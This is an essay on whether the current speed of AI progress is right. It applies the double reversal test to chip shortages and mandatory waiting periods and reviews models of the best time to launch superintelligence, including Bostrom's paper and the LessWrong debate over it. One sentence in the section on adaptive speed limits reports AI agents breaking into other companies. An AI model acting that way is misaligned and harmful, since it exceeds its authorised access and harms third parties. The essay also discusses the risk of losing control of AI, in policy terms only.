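The need to learn from real use may naturally limit the speed of AI progress. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 exchange with Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In his view, companies could not simply build an AI agent that books flights or does the shopping, because such an agent has to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations doing real tasks, which takes time. People are also slow to trust a system whose errors are expensive. A tool that writes research reports became useful sooner than an agent that spends money because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase.

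If Narayanan is right, AI advances most slowly where its mistakes do the most harm, which is roughly what a sensible planner would want. He also expects small versions of a danger to appear before large ones, giving people time to build defences, which he compares to an immune system. His account fits the comparison with the heart better than any other candidate.

However, customers who are afraid of errors protect themselves, but not the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the same model. Narayanan's limit is also a maximum, and the best speed may be well below it.

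Cotra doubted that the limit would hold. She feared that companies would focus on using AI to speed up AI research, train their systems in simulations and through internal use, and put little effort into products until they had something far more capable. The outside world would then get little warning. She wanted Narayanan to be right, because an AI that needed billions of examples for each job would be safer.

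The evidence from 2026 favours Cotra on how fast AI's abilities grow. METR's team at Anthropic attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI's own work inside the company. Narayanan had said he would substantially change his views if he saw AI companies deferring to their own systems across broad areas of work, such as leading teams and handling purchases. METR's finding falls short of that, and he may still be right that AI will change the rest of the economy gradually. But gradual change elsewhere does little to slow research within a few companies.

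### Law, habit and caution

Another defence of the present speed appeals to the wisdom of existing arrangements. Most people don't know why most parts of a complicated society are the way they are, so a change is more likely to break something than to improve it. On this view, reluctance to change things is a sensible rule for people with limited knowledge, not a bias. It would have served the world well when lead was first added to petrol.

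One reply is that arrangements can survive even if they benefit only their owners. Supermarkets put sweets beside the till because they sell well there, not because this benefits shoppers. Another reply is that too much reluctance would have delayed the internet. These replies show that caution has drawbacks, not that it is wrong in general.

The defence that existing arrangements have earned trust by lasting is particularly weak for AI, because its present speed is at most a few months old. Nobody has lived with that speed long enough to discover what harm it does. A person who distrusts novelty has more reason to prefer the speed of 2023, which the world has already come through, than the speed of today.

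Laws, unlike markets, are meant to produce good outcomes, and they have had longer to develop. But the laws that most affect AI's speed, such as those on liability and competition, mostly date from before anyone had to think about that speed. Laws can also slow an industry without anyone deciding by how much. Gans cites a study of medical implants that found patenting fell by 35% after a change that threatened to increase manufacturers' liability. Nobody chose the size of that drop, which may have been too large or too small.

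G. A. Cohen thought that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even if something slightly better could replace them, and Jacob Nebel has argued that this attitude can make some preferences for the status quo rational. It may justify keeping an old college or a craft, but the speed of AI progress is hardly something to cherish in this way. Anyone who wants to protect things like colleges and crafts from AI should probably want it to progress more slowly.

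### When the present speed keeps changing

A heart stays roughly the same size for most of adult life, but the speed of AI progress has changed repeatedly. METR's task lengths and Anthropic's benchmark scores suggest that AI progressed at about a quarter of its present speed in 2023 and half in 2025. Combining them is crude, because METR's data cover the whole field and Anthropic's cover a single company.

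Suppose someone thought the pace of AI progress was right in 2023, thought so again in 2025, and thinks so now. They have defended three different speeds, so if the best speed stayed the same throughout, they were exactly right at most once. They could have been approximately right each time, because a best speed of half today's is within a factor of two of all three. But if AI progress sped up fivefold from today, they could keep calling the pace right only if "right" covered everything within a factor of about four and a half of the best speed.

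Alternatively, the best speed may have risen in step with the actual one, since a sensible speed depends on circumstances. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that hold back end up advancing exactly as fast as safety does. If AI has made safety research four times as fast since 2023, the best speed may have risen fourfold too. Nobody has a good measure of the speed of safety research, but Amodei wants a slower pace so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

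The best speed could also have risen because people learned that AI was less dangerous than they had feared. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues for limits that adapt as people learn about a new technology, both by using it and by waiting. According to the paper, the 2023 call for a six-month pause looks premature, because stronger systems had since taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. But the paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies. A limit that adapts to evidence should have become stricter after that news, or at least risen more slowly, but AI progress sped up.

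AI's growing ability may be a reason to slow its progress. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic report, models in March 2024 could handle only tasks that take a person about four minutes, and later models could handle tasks that take 12 hours. Checking 12 hours of work is much harder than checking four minutes of it. A defender of rising speeds would have to argue that the benefits of stronger AI and its help with safety research have grown faster than this difficulty.

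In Gan's model, the actual speed and the best speed can move in the same direction and still be far apart. If safety research became 25% more productive, companies in a race would raise the share of their computing power used to make AI more capable from 50% to 61%. Companies acting together would also raise it, but only from 0.06% to 0.22%. Speeding up would be the right direction, but the race would still be much too fast for the companies' own joint interest.

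Opinions in the industry have changed as the speed rose. In a July 2026 statement that thezvi reprinted, OpenAI said it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Less than two months later, Altman agreed with Amodei that the time had come. He may have been wrong, but he was not treating the current speed as right by default.

### When nobody can tell which direction is better

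People who no longer believe that something steered AI to its best speed may still want to keep that speed because they don't know what changing it would do. Bostrom and Ord call this the argument from risk. A society that is probably not at a local optimum may still not know whether a small change would make things better or worse. If the possible gain is small and the possible loss very large, it may be wise not to change.

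Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty alone favours neither change nor the status quo, because the results could also be much better than anybody expects. It supports keeping things as they are only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, a distant ancestor of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen science, literature or music, and would have been wrong to reject the change because its results were unknown. Bostrom and Ord add that dangers are often easier to picture than benefits, which makes people more cautious than the odds justify.

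Their reply works less well for AI than for intelligence. A cleverer tribe would still have been in charge of its own affairs, whereas the worst fear about AI is that people will lose control for good. Roussel and colleagues allow for this by letting the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence exceed anything a state could gain by building it first. If such a loss is likely enough, the expected losses from speeding up exceed the expected gains.

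The argument from risk favours slowing down over keeping today's speed. Unless the curve of value against speed bends right around today's speed, a small slowdown should gain on average about as much as a small speed-up would lose. The argument can justify keeping today's speed over changes in either direction only if the uncertainty is centred on that speed, which needs its own justification.

Someone who has no idea whether faster or slower AI progress would be better may reasonably do nothing, just as a voter may abstain. Campaigning takes effort, and they have no reason to think it would help. But abstaining leaves AI on its default path, which probably leads to faster progress. They would have to act to keep AI at its present speed, and their ignorance counts against acting as much as anyone else's would.

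They could also try to learn more, though doing so may require a different speed. Going faster reveals the harms of AI sooner if they show up only when people use it, as in the model that Gans prefers, but waiting is better if researchers can discover them in a laboratory given enough time.

When people are unsure, a compromise between two actions, such as going at half-speed, can be worse than either. A driver on a long, empty road may begin to wonder whether she has already passed her hotel. Whether she should continue or turn round, she will get there soonest at full speed, so slowing down while she wonders only makes her late. She would do better to drive on for a set distance and then turn back if she hasn't found it.

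AI differs from the hotel example because the speed itself may cause harm. A driver in thick fog is right to slow down, because that makes a crash less likely whichever direction the hotel is in. The case for half-speed therefore has to rest on the dangers of going fast, not on a wish to compromise between continuing and stopping.

If Gan's assumptions are right, there is a good case for a middle speed. A common rule that delayed the end of the critical period by a year, from 18 months to 30, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. The much longer delay, to 69 months, would cut it to 6%. The first year brings about 40% of the reduction for less than a quarter of the wait. If each company halved the share of its computing power that it uses to make AI more capable, the delay would be only about four months, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. To add a year,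 the companies would have to cut that share from 50% to about 8%.

Whether today's speed looks like a compromise depends on who is in the debate. Some people want AI progress to pause and others want it to go several times faster, so today's speed falls in between. If the most impatient people lost interest, the middle would shift towards a pause, but the consequences of each speed would stay the same.

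## The double reversal test, run on AI's speed

People who defend today's speed of AI progress often say that changing it would be too expensive or that nobody can foresee the results. Status quo bias can distort people's judgement of both the expense and the uncertainty, so Bostrom and Ord devised a longer version of their test, the double reversal test. In this test, an outside factor starts to push a quantity away from its present value, people step in to keep it there, and the factor then goes away.

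### Poison in the water

In Bostrom and Ord's story, a poison gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. The poison will cause mild brain damage and make everybody a little less intelligent. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to offset the loss, and surely people should use it.

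Many years later the poison is about to disappear. The brain damage will heal, but the therapy's effect will last, so if people do nothing they will become cleverer than they were before the disaster. To stay as they are, they would have to pour more poison into the water or undergo brain surgery, which would be absurd. Doing nothing will leave them as clever as the therapy would have made them if the water had never been poisoned. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if this result is good in the story, it would also be good for people whose water was never poisoned.

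The general rule is for someone who thinks that raising a quantity and lowering it would both be bad:

1. Imagine that a natural factor threatens to move the quantity in one direction. Would it be good to offset this and keep the quantity at its present value?
2. If so, imagine that the natural factor is later about to disappear. Would it be good to undo the offsetting measure?
3. If not, there is a strong case for taking the measure even where the natural factor never appears, unless other evidence overturns it.

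People use the therapy to keep intelligence at its present level, then let it rise because that takes no action. On Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher argues that this switch, from treating the status quo as the present level to treating it as inaction, suggests that their attachment to the present level was never a matter of principle.

Bostrom and Ord think that anyone who decides against undoing the therapy has already taken the usual defences of the status quo into account. When the poison fades, schools have to adapt their lessons to quicker pupils, just as they would after a deliberate enhancement, and the unknown dangers of a cleverer population are the same. Someone who would still let intelligence rise has accepted these drawbacks, and can't use them as an argument against enhancement.

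This covers the burden of living with a higher level of intelligence, but not the price of the therapy. By the time the poison fades, people have already paid for it, and undoing it would cost them more. Let G be the gain from the higher level once people have adjusted to it, M the price of the measure and R the price of undoing it. Letting intelligence rise is better than undoing the therapy if

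G > −R,

but using the therapy where there is no poison is worthwhile only if

G > M.

The first condition can hold even if the higher level is slightly worse. This hardly matters in the story, because the therapy is affordable and few people would take even a free, harmless pill to become duller again. It matters more with AI, where the measures can be very expensive.

Bostrom and Ord consider two other differences between the poisoned world and ours. People who have lived with the therapy for years may be less uneasy about its effects, but Bostrom and Ord think this is too minor to decide the matter. A deliberate enhancement might also set a precedent for further ones, whereas a response to a disaster might not. They reply to this by imagining a series of poisonings. People use the therapy after each one and become more intelligent each time the poison fades, until they are far more intelligent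 than anyone today. Anyone who objects has to say after which poisoning people should have left the damage untreated or prevented the recovery.

Average height, which buildings and vehicles are made to fit, passes the test. If something threatened to make everybody shorter, it might be sensible to give people growth hormone, and to stop once the threat had passed so that they didn't become taller than they are now.

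### When a chip shortage ends

Philosophers have made little use of the double reversal test. Ten years after its publication, none seemed to have applied it in an article or book. Nobody appears to have tried it on the speed of AI progress before the two scenarios below.

Let today's speed be 1, and suppose for simplicity that AI's speed is proportional to the supply of advanced chips. An earthquake damages several chip factories, which would cut the speed to 0.85, but governments pay for extra factories that keep it at 1. Some years later the damaged factories reopen. If the extra ones also stay open, AI will advance at 1.15.

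Many people would find it perverse to close working factories just to stop AI progress from speeding up by 15%. If they would leave the factories open, the test implies a strong case for building them even without an earthquake, and so for speeding AI up. Someone who began by rejecting both slightly faster and slightly slower progress has to give up one of those judgements or explain why the two situations differ.

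The cost of building and closing the factories may be enough to explain why someone would keep them after a shortage but would not have built them without one. Suppose that the faster pace is worth 3 units, that building the factories costs 5 and that closing them costs 1. Keeping them is right, because it gains 3 while closing them loses 1, but building them without a shortage would have lost 2. A person who reasons like this thinks that faster progress would be better, but not by enough to justify building the factories. If the faster pace were slightly harmful, worth −0.5, it would still be right to keep the factories, since closing them would lose more. So someone who refuses to close them may believe only that any harm from the faster pace would be small.

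Factories also make chips for phones and hospital scanners, which don't speed up the most advanced AI systems, so a better question is whether AI companies should go back to their old supply of chips if the extra ones could go to other uses at no expense. A person who says no is accepting a speed of 1.15 for its own sake.

People who want slower progress never get this far, because they would welcome the shortage, or at least wouldn't pay to offset it.

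### When a brake outlasts its purpose

The opposite scenario is closer to current events. A company needs 90 days to build each generation of models. Automated AI research shortens this to 76 days, which raises the company's speed by 18%. Governments then require a 14-day wait between generations, like the one Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, and the cycle returns to 90 days. This assumes that work on a generation can't begin until the wait is over. Some years later, AI systems have made most of the improvements they are good at finding, and automation no longer saves any time. With the wait still required, a generation takes 104 days and the company's speed falls to 0.87 times its original level.

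Under the test, anyone who would keep the wait at this point has a strong case for imposing it today, even if automation weren't speeding anything up, and so should favour slower progress than today's. Anyone who would lift it has defended a speed of 1 against both a rise and a fall, as a person might defend the present average height. That position is consistent, but it needs a reason comparable to the one that buildings and vehicles give for keeping the present height. Its defenders might say that schools, courts and the people who defend computer networks have fitted their work to the present speed, but AI has been advancing at that speed for a few months at most, while builders have had centuries to fit doorways to human height.

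Lifting a waiting period is easier than closing a factory, because a waiting period needs inspectors for as long as it lasts. Someone might lift it to avoid paying the inspectors, without believing that a speed of 1 is any better than 0.87. To find out what they think about the speed, one has to suppose that enforcing the waiting period costs nothing.

If governments had banned progress faster than 1, the ban would have slowed AI while automation was speeding it up, and would have had no effect once automation faded. The gene therapy, the extra factories and the waiting period, by contrast, all keep having an effect after they are no longer needed. The double reversal test therefore applies to Amodei's proposal for a fixed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but not to an agreement that only sets a maximum speed.

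### Answering both questions

Bostrom and Ord ran the test only on a fall in intelligence. With a natural rise, the test would have ended at once, since hardly anybody would want to offset it. With AI's speed, a person can complete the test in both directions and compare their answers.

| Extra factories, once the shortage ends | Waiting period, once automation fades | Speed that the answers favour |
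|---|---|---|
| Keep | Lift | Slightly faster than today's |
| Close | Keep | Slightly slower than today's |
| Close | Lift | Today's |
| Keep | Keep | Whatever results from doing nothing |

Someone who would keep both the factories and the wait prefers 1.15 times today's speed to today's speed, and also prefers 0.87 times. If they are judging only the speeds, today's must be worse than both the faster and the slower one, which would be as much of a coincidence as its being better than both. More probably, they are reluctant to undo anything already in place.

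That reluctance may have a good reason. In *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, Birch (2008) cites the economist Richard Layard's view that a loss affects people's happiness twice as much as a gain does, and argues that ethics should take this into account. Closing a factory may hurt its workers more than never being hired would have. Bostrom and Ord also count people's feelings among the consequences, but warn that a biased judge can misjudge their strength. Layard's point is a weaker reason to keep the waiting period, since few people depend on it for a living. Hofmann doubts that status quo bias is a leading influence on opinions about new technology. A person may keep both measures just because they distrust governments that keep changing the rules.

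The outcome changes if the episodes repeat. After five shortages, each leaving AI 15% faster, it would advance at twice today's speed, and after ten, at four times. In the story about intelligence, it is hard to say after which disaster people should refuse to become any cleverer. But people who fear losing control of AI can say when they would start closing factories, and their answer roughly shows what speed they think best. Repeated slowdowns can show this just as well. Five 14-day waits that each outlasted their purpose would stretch the 90-day cycle to 160 days and cut the speed by 44%, and some people who would keep one wait would lift the fifth.

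### A level and a rate

Intelligence is a level, like the depth of water in a bath, whereas the speed of AI progress is a rate, like the flow from the tap. Keeping the depth constant leaves the bath unchanged, but the bath may still overflow while the flow stays constant.

When the poison fades, people are as intelligent as they were before it came, so their choice closely resembles the original one. AI, however, keeps advancing at a speed of 1 throughout the chip shortage. When the shortage ends, the choice is still between 1 and 1.15, but the systems are far more powerful. METR recently estimated that the length of task AI can finish grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, systems that could handle 12-hour tasks at the start of a two-year shortage would handle 1,200-hour tasks by the end, which is about seven months' work for one person.

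Let V(s, A) be the value of advancing at speed s when AI's abilities are at level A, with A₁ the level at the start and A₂ the level when the outside factor disappears. A person who keeps the factories open, leaving their price aside, believes that

V(1.15, A₂) > V(1, A₂),

but the case for speeding up today requires

V(1.15, A₁) > V(1, A₁).

With intelligence, A hardly changes and the step from one to the other is safe. With AI, it needs a separate argument.

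Without that argument, the test can give the wrong answer. Suppose that today's speed of 1 is the best one, but that in two years the best speed will be 0.85 because stronger systems are more dangerous. Suppose too that the value of a speed falls with the square of its distance from the best one. In two years it would be right to keep the waiting period, since 0.87 is much closer to 0.85 than 1 is. The test would then imply that the wait is a good idea today even without automation, when it would make things worse. The test can also wrongly favor speeding up. If safety research had made 1.15 the best speed by the time the shortage ended, governments should keep the extra factories, but they would have no reason to build them today.

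While a brake is in place, people also build and learn things that nobody can undo. The hardest part of a brake may be persuading rivals to accept it and working out how to verify that they comply. Once that is done, keeping the brake is much easier than starting it. People would also know by then whether it had led to the kind of police state that Matthew Barnett feared from a long ban. Bostrom and Ord could reasonably say that getting used to a therapy makes little difference, but several years of inspecting AI companies would matter a great deal.

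A shorter episode reduces these problems. If automation's effect came and went within a month, task lengths would grow by only about 21%, and the choice at the end would be nearly the same as the one at the beginning. But nobody can build a chip factory in a month, and if the shortage ended before construction began, cancelling the factories would be the same decision as not building them, so the story would add nothing. A government could impose a waiting period almost overnight, and it would stay in force until somebody repealed it. The double test therefore works better for slowing AI than for speeding it up.

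### The published criticisms

Critics raised similar objections when the test was applied to intelligence. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argued that the simple reversal test offers a false choice between believing that human nature can't be improved and endorsing enhancement. He also objected that the test puts the burden of proof on people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future, whereas people who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that it is real.

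Nordmann conceded in a footnote that the charge of a false choice does not straightforwardly apply to the double test. He objected instead that this version ignores history and treats a human being as a collection of parameters, each of which can be set to its best value separately.

The objection about the burden of proof is weaker for AI, because researchers have already measured AI accelerating. In the same paper, Nordmann criticised Bostrom for asking people to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI by 2050, which he called "incredible" but which no longer looks that way. His objection to treating parameters separately is stronger. The best speed for AI depends on how fast safety research is going, and a chip shortage could slow that research too. A person would need to know who would use the chips before deciding whether to keep the extra factories.

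Birch, whose earlier work Bostrom and Ord had quoted as an example of the views they opposed, argues that both versions of the test treat the present as a fixed point on a scale, when it is a process of constant change. This objection does little damage to the argument about intelligence, because intelligence changes slowly. It matters more for AI's speed, because the level of AI keeps changing even when the rate of progress stays the same.

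Birch also objects that both versions put different kinds of harm on one scale. Raising intelligence might threaten equality, for example, while lowering it might threaten justice. Similarly, many people think faster AI progress endangers everyone while slower progress delays cures. But the double test requires only an overall verdict on each change, however different the harms are. It doesn't apply to someone who can't weigh those harms against each other.

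Christian Weidemann also criticised the double test, in a chapter on the burden of proof in applied ethics in *Size Matters*, a nanotechnology collection edited by Ach and Weidemann (2009). Danaher was more sympathetic in 2012, though he admitted on Philosophical Disquisitions that the test is hard to follow in the abstract.

### Offsetting a real acceleration

In the story of the poisoned water, nearly everyone agrees that people should use the therapy, and the interesting question is what happens afterwards. With AI, the first step is the more interesting one. People already face the question of whether to offset automation's effect, because METR's team found that AI is speeding up its own development at Anthropic. Whether to keep a brake after automation fades is a more distant question, and the answer depends on what people will have learned by then.

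Someone who thinks today's speed is right, and that going faster would be bad, can therefore say now whether they would support a measure to prevent a speed-up. The level of AI's abilities is the same in both judgements, so the difference between a level and a rate is not a problem. Many would probably not support such a measure, although they would gladly see governments build factories to offset a shortage.

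They might object only to compulsion, since a waiting period would force companies to slow down and a subsidy for factories would not. But if they would be disappointed to learn that automated research was less productive than expected, so that AI would stay at its present speed without any new rule, then they do want AI to go faster.

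## What models of the best timing imply

Someone who thinks AI is advancing at the right speed could answer the reversal test by calculating the best speed and showing that today's is close to it. Philosophers and economists have built models that could help. Most of them estimate the best date to launch a very powerful AI system, not the best speed of progress, but the average speed can be worked out from the date. If such a system would arrive in four years on the default path and the best date is eight years away, AI should advance on average at half its default speed until then.

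### A small model of waiting

A made-up model shows what the calculation involves. Suppose superintelligence is ready to launch today. If the launch goes well, everyone alive gets a very long and happy life, and if it goes badly, everyone dies. Today the chance that it goes badly is P₀. Safety research shrinks that chance at a rate k, so after t years of waiting it is P₀e^(−kt). Meanwhile, people die of the usual causes at a rate m. On average, the share of people alive today who get the long and happy life is

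S(t) = (1 − P₀e^(−kt)) × e^(−mt).

Waiting makes the launch safer, but fewer people live to see it. The share is highest when one more moment of waiting gains exactly as much as it loses, which happens at

t* = (1/k) × ln(P₀(k + m)/m).

If the number inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best time to launch is at once.

Suppose the initial risk is 20%, k is 0.1 (safety research removes roughly a tenth of the remaining risk each year) and m is 0.01 (about 1% of people die each year). The best wait is then 7.9 years. By then the risk has fallen to 9%, and on average 84% of the people alive today get the long life, compared with 80% with an immediate launch. If k is only 0.02, it is best not to wait, because the risk falls too slowly to make up for the deaths during the delay. If the initial risk is 50% and k is 0.1, the best wait is 17 years.

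Getting the date slightly wrong does little harm. Waiting 5 or 12 years instead of 7.9 lowers the share by less than one percentage point. Waiting 20 years is about as bad as not waiting. So someone who has found the best date can reasonably be indifferent to small changes to it, but the model doesn't justify the same indifference in someone who hasn't looked for the best date.

The model counts only people alive now and gives no weight to the years they live before the launch. It leaves out other dangers and the benefits of weaker AI along the way. It assumes that safety research makes steady progress without access to more advanced systems, that somebody knows the risk, and that nobody else launches first.

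### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's paper on the best time to launch superintelligence, which began circulating in February 2026, includes some of these omitted factors. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better analogy than Russian roulette, which people who want to halt AI development often use. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. The patient might still do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but not for too long.

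The paper takes a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, human extinction would be terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but the generations who would never be born don't count as a further loss.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

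(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. The figure depends heavily on the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The next version lets people wait, and works much like the small model. Bostrom also counts the years people live before the launch, but next to 1,400 years they make little difference. This table shows some of the best waiting times:

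| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research is very fast, the danger soon passes and nobody needs to wait long. When it is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the risk is extreme. The longest waits come in between. With a 95% risk that falls 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years. (The published table has 14.3, but a reader who reprogrammed the model noticed the slip, and Bostrom's formula gives the higher figure.)

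The small model and Bostrom's address nearly the same question, but with a 20% risk that falls by about a tenth each year, the best wait is 7.9 years in the small model and 8.1 months in Bostrom's. Most of the gap comes from the death rate. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% a year because a constant rate of 2.5% gives people 40 more years on average. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. At his rate, 22% of the people alive today would die during a ten-year wait, whereas at the actual rate about 8% would, or slightly more as the population aged. His rate gives the right average lifetime but greatly overstates deaths in the next few years, which matter most for a short wait. With a death rate of 1%, his formula gives a wait of 8.6 years.

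Bostrom then changes the assumptions about what people value. Some may value a year of life less the further off it is. Life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer. An extra decade may also matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would live 1,390. Each row of the table adds one of these assumptions to those in the rows above.

| Assumption | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
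|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| Extra years matter less the more one has | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The middle column barely changes, but the last column ranges from launching at once to waiting 29 years, even though the facts about AI are the same in every row. Two people who agree about every danger could still favor launch dates decades apart because one cares less about the distant future.

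### Fast at first, then a pause

All the versions so far assume that safety research improves the odds at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it will go fastest just after AGI appears. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can, and he doesn't separate it sharply from superintelligence.) Researchers can then study AGI itself instead of weaker systems, and use it to work on its own safety. He expects progress to slow again once the easiest problems are solved.

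In his main scenarios, safety research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, 25% during the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. A pause of 1.3 years just after AGI arrives would remove almost half the risk. Five years of safety research before AGI, at 5% a year, would remove less than a quarter.

In Bostrom's model, if AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best pause once it arrives is 9.4 months. If the decision-maker can also speed up the first stage, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. On his assumptions, the risk at launch is then about 10.5%, compared with about 9.4% on the slower plan, and the launch comes four and a half years sooner. If the initial risk is 80%, though, the best plan is to take the full five years to reach AGI and then pause for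 2.2 years.

Bostrom, one of the inventors of the reversal test, sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, progress should be as fast as possible for a while and then stop. This is an unusual answer to the test because it means that no constant speed, including today's, is best in those scenarios.

A weakness of this advice is that it depends on being able to stop. A commenter on Bostrom's paper compared the plan to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. If companies raced to AGI, several might reach it at almost the same time, and any that paused would lose its place. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he concedes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only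 a few months long. That might be long enough for the 3.6-month pause his model recommends in the less dangerous cases, but not for a pause of 1.3 years.

The advice also depends on knowing when to start slowing down. If Amodei is right about how much today's models can already teach safety researchers, the period of rapid safety progress may have begun before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived, in which case Bostrom's reasoning would favour slowing down now.

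Two of the paper's refinements affect how its numbers should be used. The first is that if researchers can check from time to time how dangerous a system is, the best plan is to launch when the tests go well and keep working when they don't, rather than to set a date in advance. Bostrom warns that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. The second is that the best time to launch depends on who is choosing. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better. In the small model, with a 20% risk and k at 0.1, a person with a 10% chance of dying each year should want to launch at once, while a person with a 0.1% chance should want to wait 30 years. If people consider only their own prospects, no single speed is best for everyone.

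### The argument over existing people

The paper set off a long dispute on LessWrong, mostly about the person-affecting view. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that besides long and pleasant lives, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that the view is correct, but regards it as one component of a more complicated morality and thinks it useful to work out what each component implies. He added that love for one's parents favours an early launch as much as love for one's children favours a late one.

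Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher. He called it "deeply sociopathic" to gamble with humanity's future for the sake of one's own survival, and argued that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have bet everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. Habryka cited rules on nuclear waste and the climate, in which governments plan decades or centuries ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on these things than on the comfort of living people, and often leave debts to later generations.

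That describes how governments behave, not how they should. Still, Habryka doesn't need to show that people care about the future as much as about themselves, because caring a little is enough to change the result. The commenter who found the slip in Bostrom's table reran his basic model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls 10% a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. These people's remaining life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. In every case the commenter tried, the wait was at least four years.

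Another commenter on Bostrom's paper, cousin_it, argued that a badly handled launch could lead to something worse than everyone dying. For example, a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's calculation treats a failed launch simply as death. If failure were instead as bad as success is good, the highest risk worth taking, when the only alternative is never launching, would fall from 97% to 49%.

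Another complaint was that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine will greatly extend lives without superintelligence. He agrees that this matters. If people became confident that ageing would soon slow by 90%, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people alive today would survive the wait. He doubts this will happen soon, since progress has been slow, but says AI short of superintelligence could help. That would be a reason to speed up medical uses of AI while slowing frontier development.

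Some critics worried about the 97% figure. One noted that the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Few people would accept the second bargain. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance.

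The same critic suspected that following the model would put off the launch forever, because each year the best launch date would again be a few years away. This is a mistake as long as safety research continues, because after a year the risk is lower and the best remaining wait is a year shorter. But Bostrom describes a real danger of endless delay if the people who control the date are always healthy and middle-aged, since they may always prefer to leave the launch to their successors.

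### If future generations count

Bostrom had planned to analyse the best timing for humanity as a whole, including everyone who might be born later. He left that for future work, which he said might never get done. In a 2003 paper, he argued that even very long delays can be best from this viewpoint if they make extinction less likely.

The small model can show why. For humanity as a whole, people dying of old age does not reduce the value of the future, because others take their place. Waiting is bad mainly because some other disaster, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, might end everything first. So m becomes the yearly chance of such a disaster. With an initial risk of 20% and k at 0.1, the best waits are as follows:

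| Yearly loss from waiting (m) | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | None | 20% |
| 1% | 7.9 years | 9.1% |
| 0.5% | 14.4 years | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 30.1 years | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 53.0 years | 0.1% |

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) reaches the same kind of answer. Humanity should stop waiting once another year of safety research would raise its chance of survival by no more than that year's other dangers would lower it. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. If safety techniques spread to such people, they may launch AGI earlier, so better safety research won't always make the world safer.

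This trade-off rests on a distinction between state risks and step risks, which *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* credits to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, grows with the time people spend exposed to it. A step risk belongs to a single transition, such as the launch of superintelligence. Bostrom imagined a device that would speed up large-scale developments, such as new technology and economic growth, while daily life went on at its usual pace. Switching it on would shorten humanity's exposure to state risks, provided that a safer condition lay ahead. It would not directly reduce a step risk, because people would still have to go through the transition, and the risk depends on how well prepared they are when they reach it.

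Speeding up AI alone differs from switching on this device, which would also speed up much of the preparation. A company that automates its research into more capable models reaches the dangerous step sooner, and if its safety work doesn't keep pace, it arrives less prepared. The state risks from nuclear weapons and plagues are a reason to speed up AI only to the extent that AI would reduce them.

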